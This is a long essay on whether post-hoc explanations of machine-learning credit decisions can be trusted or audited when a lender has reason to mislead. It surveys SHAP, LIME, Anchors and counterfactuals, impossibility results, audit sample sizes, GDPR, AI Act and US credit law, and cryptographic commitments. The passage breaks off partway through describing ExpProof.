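One remedy is to take the choice away from the bank. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which explanation method providers should use in which situation, and to give the people affected a say. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. Hinns and colleagues also trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

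If a bank must use one method with the same settings for every applicant, it can no longer look at an applicant's file and pick the explanation least likely to cause trouble. But Goethals and colleagues accept that disclosure would not remove every opportunity for manipulation, and the same seems true of a fixed method.

The bank would still choose the model, so it could train several equally accurate ones, see which features the official method highlights for each, and keep the one that produces the most convenient letters. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object, even with access to all the code and training data. It is unclear on what grounds the examiner could call a neural network the wrong one if it predicts well on the bank's own data.

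A regulator could also specify the comparison data, for example by requiring banks to use all of last year's applicants. That would settle which row of the table goes into the letter, but the bank could still choose how to represent the features, which matters a great deal.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the SHAP method fixed and changed how the data was represented. For one person in a US census dataset, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and used a typical age for each range, age fell to fifth place, although the model's prediction stayed the same. Merging racial categories, such as White and Black or White and Asian, could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts often group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons,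 so an examiner would find it hard to show that a bank had done it to mislead.

The regulator could write rules about this too, but each new rule would take it closer to designing the bank's model. It might reasonably decide to leave the bank some freedom. Accountants also have several defensible ways to spread the cost of a machine over its lifetime, and accounts are still useful when every company follows the same rules. Whether a standard explanation would be useful in the same way depends on what the applicant could learn from it.

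### What a standard explanation could tell the applicant

The applicant might want to know whether a higher income would have helped, but he often can't learn this from a SHAP attribution. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives the formula for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, where each term can be a curve. The attribution to income is the value of the income term for this applicant minus its average value over the comparison group. The formula doesn't depend on whether the curve is rising or falling at his income, so two models could give him the same attribution of −10 even though a raise would improve his score under one and lower it under the other.

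In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this for every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the comparison average. Second, when a model is a sum of separate terms, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have these properties.

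"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" shows that, in a class of models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks, one can choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and find a model that has both. So there is always a model whose output rises with a feature near the applicant and another whose output falls, with identical attributions. If a rule for reading attributions identifies every rising model with at least 90% probability, it also mistakes some falling model for a rising one with at least 90% probability, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

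The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which SHAP works well, and attributions might work better on real networks than in the theorem's worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead, an option available to the engineer but not to the applicant.

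Günther and colleagues ask how much any explanation reveals about the model. The refusal rules out every model the bank might be using that would have accepted the applicant, and a useful explanation should narrow down the rest. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit arbitrary data. SHAP explanations and ordinary counterfactuals are informative if the bank is using a decision tree with a known maximum depth, but not if the tree could be any size.

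This standard matters even to someone who only wants a loan. If the letter correctly states that £45,000 would have been enough, he can aim for that. But if the model could be any decision tree, he can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough, or that £45,000 would still be enough once he is a year older. To infer either, he needs to know that the model is reasonably simple or that the explanation holds for people similar to him. Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could supply this information, but the applicant would then have to trust the bank about that as well.

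*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a different theorem. No single attribution method can always point people towards a better result and also give similar answers to similar people. Suppose a lender approves small loans and large ones but refuses those in between. Someone just below the middle of the refused range should ask for less, and someone just above it should ask for more, so they need opposite advice even though their applications are nearly identical. One way around this is to give people a set of explanations instead of one.

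### Replies from defenders of post-hoc explanations

Wachter and colleagues also recommended giving people several explanations, which would help the applicant if someone other than the bank chose them. But if the bank chooses from more than 100 counterfactuals, it could send him five and still leave out every one that mentions his group.

Other defenders argue that an explanation can be useful without being exact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which leave out or distort some facts but still help scientists understand the world. The comparison holds only if the people using an explanation stay aware of where it departs from the model it explains. A scientist with access to the model can investigate this, but the applicant can't, and the bank has little reason to tell him. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in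 medical AI* (2025) answers critics who think such explanations give doctors no real understanding. Both defences concern largely cooperative contexts, where Bordt and colleagues also accept that post-hoc explanations can be valuable, so neither gives much support for relying on them in the refused applicant's case.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) advises policymakers to ask first whether the companies they regulate have natural incentives to act in good faith. Where companies lack those incentives, explanations can still help if they document how the company made its important development decisions, so that overseers can challenge those decisions. For example, a bank might have to explain to a regulator why it compares applicants only with members of their own group. The regulator can judge that reason without first settling which attribution is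 correct.

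## Can outsiders catch a false explanation by comparing it with decisions?

Many loan applicants together could catch a false reason for refusal by comparing their cases, though one applicant can't check it alone. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan and tells him that it refuses everyone who rents and earns under £30,000. Both are true of him, so the reason fits his case, but he doesn't know how the bank treats other people. If he meets a woman who rents, earns £28,000 and got a loan from the same bank, their two cases show that the stated reason is false.

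Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different, plausible reason. They prove that a provider can likewise give false reasons for a model's decisions, and that no single explanation will expose it. But the false reasons must conflict with the provider's answers about somebody else, so people who collect enough answers could in principle find a contradiction.

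### What the applicants would compare

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases outsiders need to catch a false explanation by comparing it with decisions. In the paper's setting, an auditor or a group of applicants has a random sample of cases and knows the applicant's details, the decision and the explanation for each. They can't choose the cases or look inside the model.

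Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region that contains the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside that region. In the example, the region is everyone who rents and earns under £30,000, and the rule is "refuse". A method called Anchors produces explanations of this form. It gives a range for some of the features and reports what share of the people within those ranges get the same decision. LIME gives no explicit region, but its weighted sum can serve as a rule that draws a straight boundary between acceptances and refusals near the applicant.

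The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. Suppose the rule rejects all applicants who rent and earn under £30,000. If there are 1,000 such applicants and the model accepts 50 of them, the local loss is 5%.

To judge all the explanations together, the auditor picks a threshold γ, such as 10%. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because a few terrible explanations could produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

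Locality, written λ, is the share of all applicants who fall inside the smallest region that any explanation uses. A bank could get a local loss of zero by drawing each region around a single applicant, but he would then learn from the letter only that the bank had refused him. At the other extreme, a region containing everyone would need a rule that could replace the whole model.

### How many letters they would need

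A rule about a region can be tested only with cases from that region. If one applicant in 10,000 falls in the region, a pool of 5,000 letters will probably contain nobody else from it. In that case, nothing in the pool could contradict what the bank wrote about the region. The applicants would need about 200,000 letters to get 20 cases from it.

They might still hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, even if no single region has enough cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out in the worst case by constructing models for which a handful of cases from a region reveals nothing about whether its explanation is accurate. Their lower bound holds for any auditing method and nearly any distribution of applicants. There is always some model, with some set of explanations, for which the auditor's estimate of the explainability loss is wrong at least a third of the time if the number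 of cases is at most

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two error margins, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the estimated share of bad explanations. The paper also gives a method that succeeds with roughly 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases. The method splits the pool in half and uses the cases in one half to test the explanations in the other. For small margins, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of letters needed.

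Later theoretical work by Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) supports this result. *Learning Conditional Averages* studies how to estimate the average decision in a neighbourhood around each person, which an auditor of Anchors has to do. This takes a lot of data when there are many small regions that don't overlap, because evidence about one region doesn't help estimate the average in another. They also found that the task can be impossible even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the averages also depend on who applies.

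### The three spheres

The size of the regions in practice therefore matters a lot. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which an accurate explanation needs a tiny region. Every applicant's features place them on one of three nested spheres, with a third of the applicants on each. The model accepts everyone on the middle sphere and refuses everyone else. An explanation consists of a ball around the applicant and a flat boundary that should separate acceptances from refusals inside the ball.

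A large ball around an applicant on the outer sphere contains curved pieces of the other spheres, which no flat boundary can separate properly. A ball small enough for the curves to look flat contains hardly any other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the applicants in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all applicants, where d is the number of features.

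That limit is one case in 9 with 3 features, one in 19,683 with 10, and about one in 1.16 billion with 20. If everyone in the world applied to this bank, a ball of the 20-feature size would contain about seven people.

The lower bound concerns boxes in which everyone should get the same decision, as in Anchors, while this theorem about spheres concerns balls with a flat boundary, as in LIME and gradient-based methods. Combining the two therefore does not prove that checking a LIME explanation with 20 features takes a billion letters. The intuition still applies, since nobody can test a rule about a region without other cases from it, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that similar examples can force Anchors into tiny regions too.

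False explanations may be easier to catch with real credit data than with the spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give useful explanations that an auditor can check when the data is a table with few features. For images, they argue that the region each explanation covers must be extremely small, but they base this on how published explanations look, not on measurements.

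SHAP falls outside the framework because its attributions don't specify a clear region or rule. If the bank writes to an applicant that income contributed −10 to his score, he can't tell which other applicants this statement covers or what it predicts for them. He therefore can't check it against the pooled letters.

An explanation can also pass the check and still mislead. Suppose the bank refuses people because of their postcode, and nearly everyone who rents and earns under £30,000 lives in the postcodes it avoids. The rule about renters then matches the decisions almost perfectly but hides the reason for them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low explainability loss as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. Their method also assumes a random sample, but people who were refused are probably more likely to join such a pool.

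They conclude that a group of applicants can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy, and that checking them requires an auditor with more access to the model. This could include access to the weights, but even being able to choose inputs changes the problem.

### Testing the decisions instead

An auditor who can query the model can invent applicants from a small region instead of waiting for real ones. But Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do this, she no longer needs the bank's explanations. She can test the decisions directly for discrimination, using data and fairness measures she chooses. She is better off ignoring the bank's explanations, because the bank has no reason to pick ones that reveal discrimination. Some of her tests may resemble an explanation method, but she designs and runs them herself, so she avoids the choices of method, settings, model and comparison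 data that let a bank shape its explanations.

The simplest direct test is to change one trait and see whether the decision changes. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how associations test a bouncer by sending several people who differ only in a trait such as skin colour. If he admits some and refuses others, they have evidence of discrimination whatever reason he gives. An auditor can test a loan model the same way by submitting an application twice with only one feature changed.

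According to *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), an auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) · log(1/δ) random pairs to detect a feature that changes the decision in a share ε of them, with a chance δ of missing it. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs and she accepts a 5% chance of missing it, about 300 pairs are enough. The number does not depend on the model's complexity or on how many features it has.

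*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the idea to software that scores job applications. The auditor scores each application before and after neutralising the features that can stand in for a protected trait. If the outcome changes, the auditor flags the decision and uses the change as evidence. This requires two queries per decision. The auditor has to list the stand-ins in advance, and the test misses any that she leaves out.

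Auditors can also save queries by choosing each batch of inputs based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested this approach on language models that detect hate speech or guess people's professions from their biographies. The approach needed substantially fewer queries than the comparison methods to estimate unfairness with the same accuracy, and it used no explanations.

Direct testing also has limits. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know what the provider's real users are like can get a biased estimate. Suppose a bank treats two groups differently only when they earn under £25,000. An auditor whose invented applicants mostly earn more than that will underestimate the difference. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that queries can settle every legal question about a model, and they leave open which questions queries can settle.

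### When explanations make an audit faster

Yadav and colleagues make the best case for using explanations in an audit. They show that one counterfactual explanation is enough to tell whether a linear model is sensitive to a particular feature.

Suppose a bank scales income and a postcode rating from 0 to 10, and lends if 3 × income + 4 × rating is at least 32. An applicant with 1 on both features scores 7. The closest applicant who would get the loan has an income of 4 and a rating of 5, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 32. Income is higher by 3 and the rating by 4, in the same proportion as the weights.

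A linear model has a flat decision boundary, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, in the direction given by the model's weights. If the closest counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that feature therefore has no weight. A single counterfactual can show whether the model uses the feature for every applicant, which might otherwise require comparing hundreds of pairs of applicants.

Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. In the worst case, Anchors save no queries. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that an applicant takes through the tree as the explanation. On a credit default dataset with a tree 15 levels deep, their auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that the model used sex, whereas random testing needed 905. On US census data with a tree 9 levels deep, the figures were 11 and 248. So explanations can still help an auditor who can query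 the model by showing her where to look, as they do for an engineer.

The single-query result holds only if the counterfactual is the closest one and the auditor knows that the model is linear. Günther and colleagues call the closest counterfactual a strong one, and they call any applicant who gets a different decision a weak one. They point out that practical algorithms search only nearby and return weak counterfactuals, which can leave out a feature that has a large weight.

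The result also requires honest answers, which Yadav and colleagues assume. If the bank answers every query using a model other than the one it actually uses for decisions, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer her queries, but she would then have to trust that party instead of the bank.

Yadav and colleagues also consider a bank that reports its decisions truthfully but lies in its explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions and could catch the bank changing them. The auditor can test an Anchors explanation by sampling people from its region and counting how many get the stated decision. Measuring that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples by their formula. Detecting a feature that matters in 1% of pairs takes about 300 pairs and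 no explanation. They conclude that an auditor who thinks the bank is likely to lie should skip Anchors and test pairs, so they agree with Bordt and colleagues about Anchors explanations.

### Checking a counterfactual

A counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution because an auditor can test its prediction with a single query. An attribution of −10 to income doesn't predict the result of any particular query, so she could check it only by repeating the calculation with the bank's method and comparison data.

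The claim that a counterfactual is the closest one is much harder to check. She can disprove it by finding one closer applicant whom the model accepts, but to confirm it she must rule out every closer applicant. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling them all out can be computationally hard for some types of model. They propose sampling applicants who are closer than the bank's counterfactual and, whenever the model accepts one, searching again within that smaller distance. They acknowledge that this won't always work well.

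A dishonest bank can mislead an auditor with a counterfactual that is true but not the closest. In the example with the postcode rating, the bank could tell the applicant that he needs an income of 9.33 if his rating stays at 1. This is true because 3 × 9.33 + 4 × 1 comes to 32 after rounding. An auditor who took this for the closest counterfactual would wrongly conclude that postcodes have no weight.

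She can catch the bank with a paired test. If she keeps the income at 1 and raises only the rating, the model accepts the applicant once the rating reaches 7.25. This shows that postcodes matter. It also shows that the bank's counterfactual wasn't the closest, because it was 8.33 away from the applicant and hers is 6.25 away. But she learns this by testing the decisions, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and the bank's explanation helps little.

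Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. Without access to the model, the applicant can test this counterfactual only by earning more and applying again, unless someone else in the pool has that income and almost the same other details. Even so, a bank takes a greater risk with a false counterfactual than with a misleading attribution, because a single case can prove the counterfactual false.

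### When the provider knows it is being tested

Direct tests work only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found before the regulators could see it. As a result, the platform looked better to the regulators than it would have to its users.

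A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of 400 cases, half from each of two groups, in which the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is one percentage point above the limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor has secretly learned the model's real answers for 20 of the cases, perhaps by posing as an ordinary customer, the chance that at least one of the two changed answers is among those 20 is only about one in ten.

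An auditor's prior knowledge helps only if she keeps it private. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a provider who knows which answers she would find plausible can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair. A bank can do this if she compares its answers with a public dataset, since it can consult the same dataset. With private data, she can limit, but not eliminate, the unfairness the bank can hide before its answers look suspicious.

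Pooled letters have an advantage because the bank made those decisions before anyone asked about them. But the bank could add false cases to the pool. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a group of auditors in which one secretly works for the platform. Cryptographic proofs can show that the group did its calculations correctly, but not that each member entered the model's real answers. A group of applicants must therefore also make a trust assumption about its own members.

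An auditor can sometimes let the provider do most of the work without having to trust its results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider runs the many evaluations needed to support a statistical claim, and the auditor repeats a much smaller number of them. The claim covers one fixed model, so the auditor still needs other evidence that customers are served by the same model.

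Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test cases in a much longer list. The provider answers every case, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve only the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. Since the provider doesn't know which cases count, it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and each false answer is another chance to get caught. This approach needs no change to the model, but the provider must agree to answer the whole list. A regulator may be able to order a bank to do that, but a group of applicants can't.

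## What do laws that promise an explanation assume about the provider?

A legislature can require a bank to explain a refusal truthfully, which a refused applicant can't do. Laws in the EU and the United States require lenders to give reasons for automated refusals, and the table lists the main duties for credit decisions. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" only for the company that develops a system and calls the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so the table and the discussion of the Act use "developer" and "deployer".

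| Law | Who explains | To whom | What they must explain | Who can check | Applies to credit models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The company that makes the automated assessment | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Data protection authority, courts | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | The deployer, such as a bank | How to interpret and use the system's output | Market surveillance authority | From December 2027 |
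| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Market surveillance authority | Unclear before December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | The specific reasons for the refusal | Federal regulators, courts | Now |

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and Article 22 lets them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

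The customer is known as CK in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to this information, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest, and lost in October 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received enough information. CK then took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her.

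The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. With these, someone could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. This list resembles the pool of letters that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied, except that the company would have to supply it.

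The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitles people to enough information to check that an explanation is accurate. The Vienna court thought the right to an explanation would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply incorrect information.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it reached in their case. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and can't use the system's complexity as an excuse not to. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

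The judges gave CK much less help with verification. The GDPR lets her check that Dun & Bradstreet's data about her are correct, but the judges did not add a general right to whatever she needs to check the explanation itself. They did require the company to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but they don't help the recipient recognise one. The expert's list would have helped, since a specialist can test a formula, but the judges were mainly concerned with whether CK could understand what she received. A company may provide both a readable summary and the formula, but under this judgment the summary can be enough.

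CK had reason to be suspicious only because the company's information contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score and a plausible reason, nothing would have looked wrong.

### What happens to trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must now give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

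The Vienna court had suggested that an authority or court could use the confidential material to check whether the explanation given to the applicant, CK, was accurate. The Court of Justice spoke only of balancing the company's interests against hers. But the GDPR separately gives authorities the power to obtain any information they need for their work, so an Austrian official could ask for the formula and recalculate the score. CK would then have to trust the official, and the official would need some reason to believe the company had used that formula to score her.

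The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reacted within two weeks by writing to the trade association for financial service providers. It told providers to expect a high standard, and said that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that each explanation had to address the individual's case.

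The authority said it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to explain or cooperate. It can fine a company even if its managers didn't know about the conduct. The letter doesn't describe how officials would test whether an explanation is true.

The GDPR may change. A separate proposal to amend it was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

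### The AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Bordt and colleagues analysed an early draft, which seemed to call for an account of how the system works overall rather than the true reason behind each output. They concluded that this was not a duty to explain in the computer scientist's sense.

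A software vendor shares more interests with the bank that buys its model than the bank shares with an applicant it refuses. The bank wants a model that predicts defaults, and the vendor wants to keep a customer. Article 13 therefore applies in a more cooperative context, although a vendor may still overstate its model's accuracy to make a sale.

The applicant's own right comes from *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. It applies to most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit assessment. The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer bases on a model's score.

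A loan officer who uses a vendor's model may know little about it beyond the vendor's instructions. If those instructions are wrong, even an honest bank will pass the error on to the applicant, who therefore has to trust both the bank and the vendor.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR right.

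In July 2026, the EU also postponed much of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), including Article 13 and the other rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The *National Law Review* confirms in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that credit assessment is among the postponed uses.

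The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Before the change, the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told consumers that they would have the right in Article 86 from 2 August 2026, and formally they do. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

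The EU's AI Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it also removes the right to an explanation under Article 86 for these systems. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under that article, although it would still owe one under the GDPR for fully automated refusals.

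The Act also depends on national authorities that often don't exist yet. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) reports that several countries still hadn't appointed theirs a year after the deadline.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers, but only over certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The amendment lets the office inspect a company's premises, question its staff, appoint independent auditors, and order the company to provide access to a system and explain it. The office can fine a company for giving it misleading information. A bank that trains its own credit model on its own customer records would normally answer to a national authority instead.

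### US credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons, and telling him that he failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

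But the commentary lets the lender choose how to pick the principal reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just qualified. It may also use other methods if they produce substantially similar results.

Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 10 for the length of his credit history. The averages are 30 and 25 among all applicants, and 18 and 24 among those who barely qualified. Compared with all applicants, he is 20 points short on income and 15 on credit history, so income comes first. Compared with those who barely qualified, he is 8 points short on income and 14 on credit history, so credit history comes first. When there are dozens of factors and the letter has room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors he hears about.

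The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that he had lived at his address for too short a time.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders that rely on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

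### Who can use these rights?

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need an explanation before they can complain effectively. Under its proposal, a consumer would first ask the company for an explanation, then complain to the authority if the answer suggests a breach. BEUC also wants companies to explain important decisions without being asked. It expects the added scrutiny to discourage companies from using discriminatory criteria that would otherwise stay hidden.

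This argument is strongest for honest mistakes about the applicant. If a bank refuses him because of a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, he can see the error when he reads the letter. He doesn't need access to the model, because he knows his own debts better than the bank does. CK's right to check her personal data is useful for the same reason.

An explanation also puts the bank's account of its decision on record. If a court later obtains the model, the applicant can compare it with that account, and a bank that has given a specific reason will find it harder to invent a better one.

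In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to an explanation may offer people little protection, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use one. They called this a "transparency fallacy" and compared it to relying on privacy notices that nobody reads. They had more confidence in the parts of the GDPR that place duties on organisations from the start, such as impact assessments and certification.

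CK's case largely supports them. More than five years after she won a final court ruling, judges were still working out what explanation the company owed her over a €10 phone contract. Few people would have persisted, but because she did, every company under the same rule now has to meet a clearer standard, including towards people who will never sue. BEUC itself accepts that without good guidelines the AI Act's right could become "a purely formal obligation".

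### Can penalties replace checking?

A legislature might try to make lying so expensive that nobody needs to check explanations. The penalty then has to be large enough to offset the small chance of getting caught. Suppose a false reason saves a bank $200 on average in complaints and lawsuits. If one false reason in ten is discovered, a penalty above $2,000 makes lying unprofitable. If only one in a thousand is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual lawsuit, on top of any actual loss and legal costs.

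A penalty for false statements also doesn't cover a bank that chooses the most convenient of several correct attributions. The bank breaks the law if it sends a false counterfactual or claims not to use postcodes when it does. But regulators could punish it for choosing a convenient attribution only under a rule about how to choose, and the US commentary expressly leaves lenders some choice.

Court-ordered disclosure can address part of this problem. In a lawsuit, a judge can let an expert examine the model under a duty of confidentiality and run the paired tests that the applicant couldn't. A bank that gives the expert a different model has to deceive a court and probably needs several engineers to keep quiet about it, which is much riskier than sending a misleading letter. But someone has to sue first, and an applicant who has received a plausible letter has no obvious reason to.

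Repeated dealings help more. Each applicant may meet the bank only once, but a regulator deals with it for years and can examine a random sample of its letters. Suppose an official tests one letter in 100 against the model and can recognise a false one. The official has a 1% chance of catching a single false letter, but a 63% chance of catching at least one if the bank sends 100, and a 95% chance if it sends 300. The official will therefore probably miss an occasional lie but detect a policy of lying. If penalties are heavy, the official can test fewer letters and still deter the bank.

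This works only if the official has access to the model and the skill to test it. Bordt and colleagues doubt that regulation can ever fully align the interests of a company using a black box with those of the public.

The official also has to test the model that refused the applicant, but the bank may have retrained it several times by the time she examines last year's letters. The European Union's AI Office can order companies to keep the data and documents it needs, which deters them from deleting evidence once an investigation has begun. But such an order doesn't let the official verify that the model a bank kept is the one that refused the applicant.

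## What can a provider do to make its explanation checkable?

A bank can help an official check which model it was using when it refused an applicant. Before making any decisions, the bank publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. When it later hands over a model, the official can recompute the string and see whether it matches the published one.

A bank can go further and attach to every letter a proof that it computed the explanation from those weights, without revealing the weights. Or it can publish a model so simple that applicants can work out its decisions themselves. Either option reduces what an applicant has to take on trust, but what the applicant still has to trust depends on the option.

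### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. It is binding, meaning that the bank can't find a second set of weights that gives the same string, and hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the weights from it. A simple way to make one is to attach a long secret random number to the file of weights and put both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if any part of the file changes. All applicants must see the same string, because otherwise the bank could use a different model for each of them.

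A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank prove a fact about the committed weights, such as that they lead to a refusal for a particular applicant. The bank can always produce a proof that passes the check if the statement is true, and has only a negligible chance of passing if it is false. The applicant learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a checker can verify the result without redoing the multiplication by using an old trick called Freivalds's check. Suppose the bank claims that grids A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give C. Redoing this by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If any entry of C is wrong,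 the two results almost certainly differ, as long as the bank fixed C before it knew r.

In this version the checker sees the grids. A zero-knowledge proof applies related random tests to numbers that the bank has committed to but not shown, and the bank mixes random values into its answers so that they don't reveal the weights. The bank can also derive the random tests by hashing everything it has committed to so far. The bank then can't predict the tests when it fixes its numbers, and anyone can check the proof later without talking to the bank.

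### Proving a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues' system, ExpProof, uses these tools for a bank that must explain its decisions but wants to keep its model secret. It works in four steps.

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to the settings of the explanation method. The number and size of the model's layers are public.
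2. The applicant sends his details and a random number of his own.
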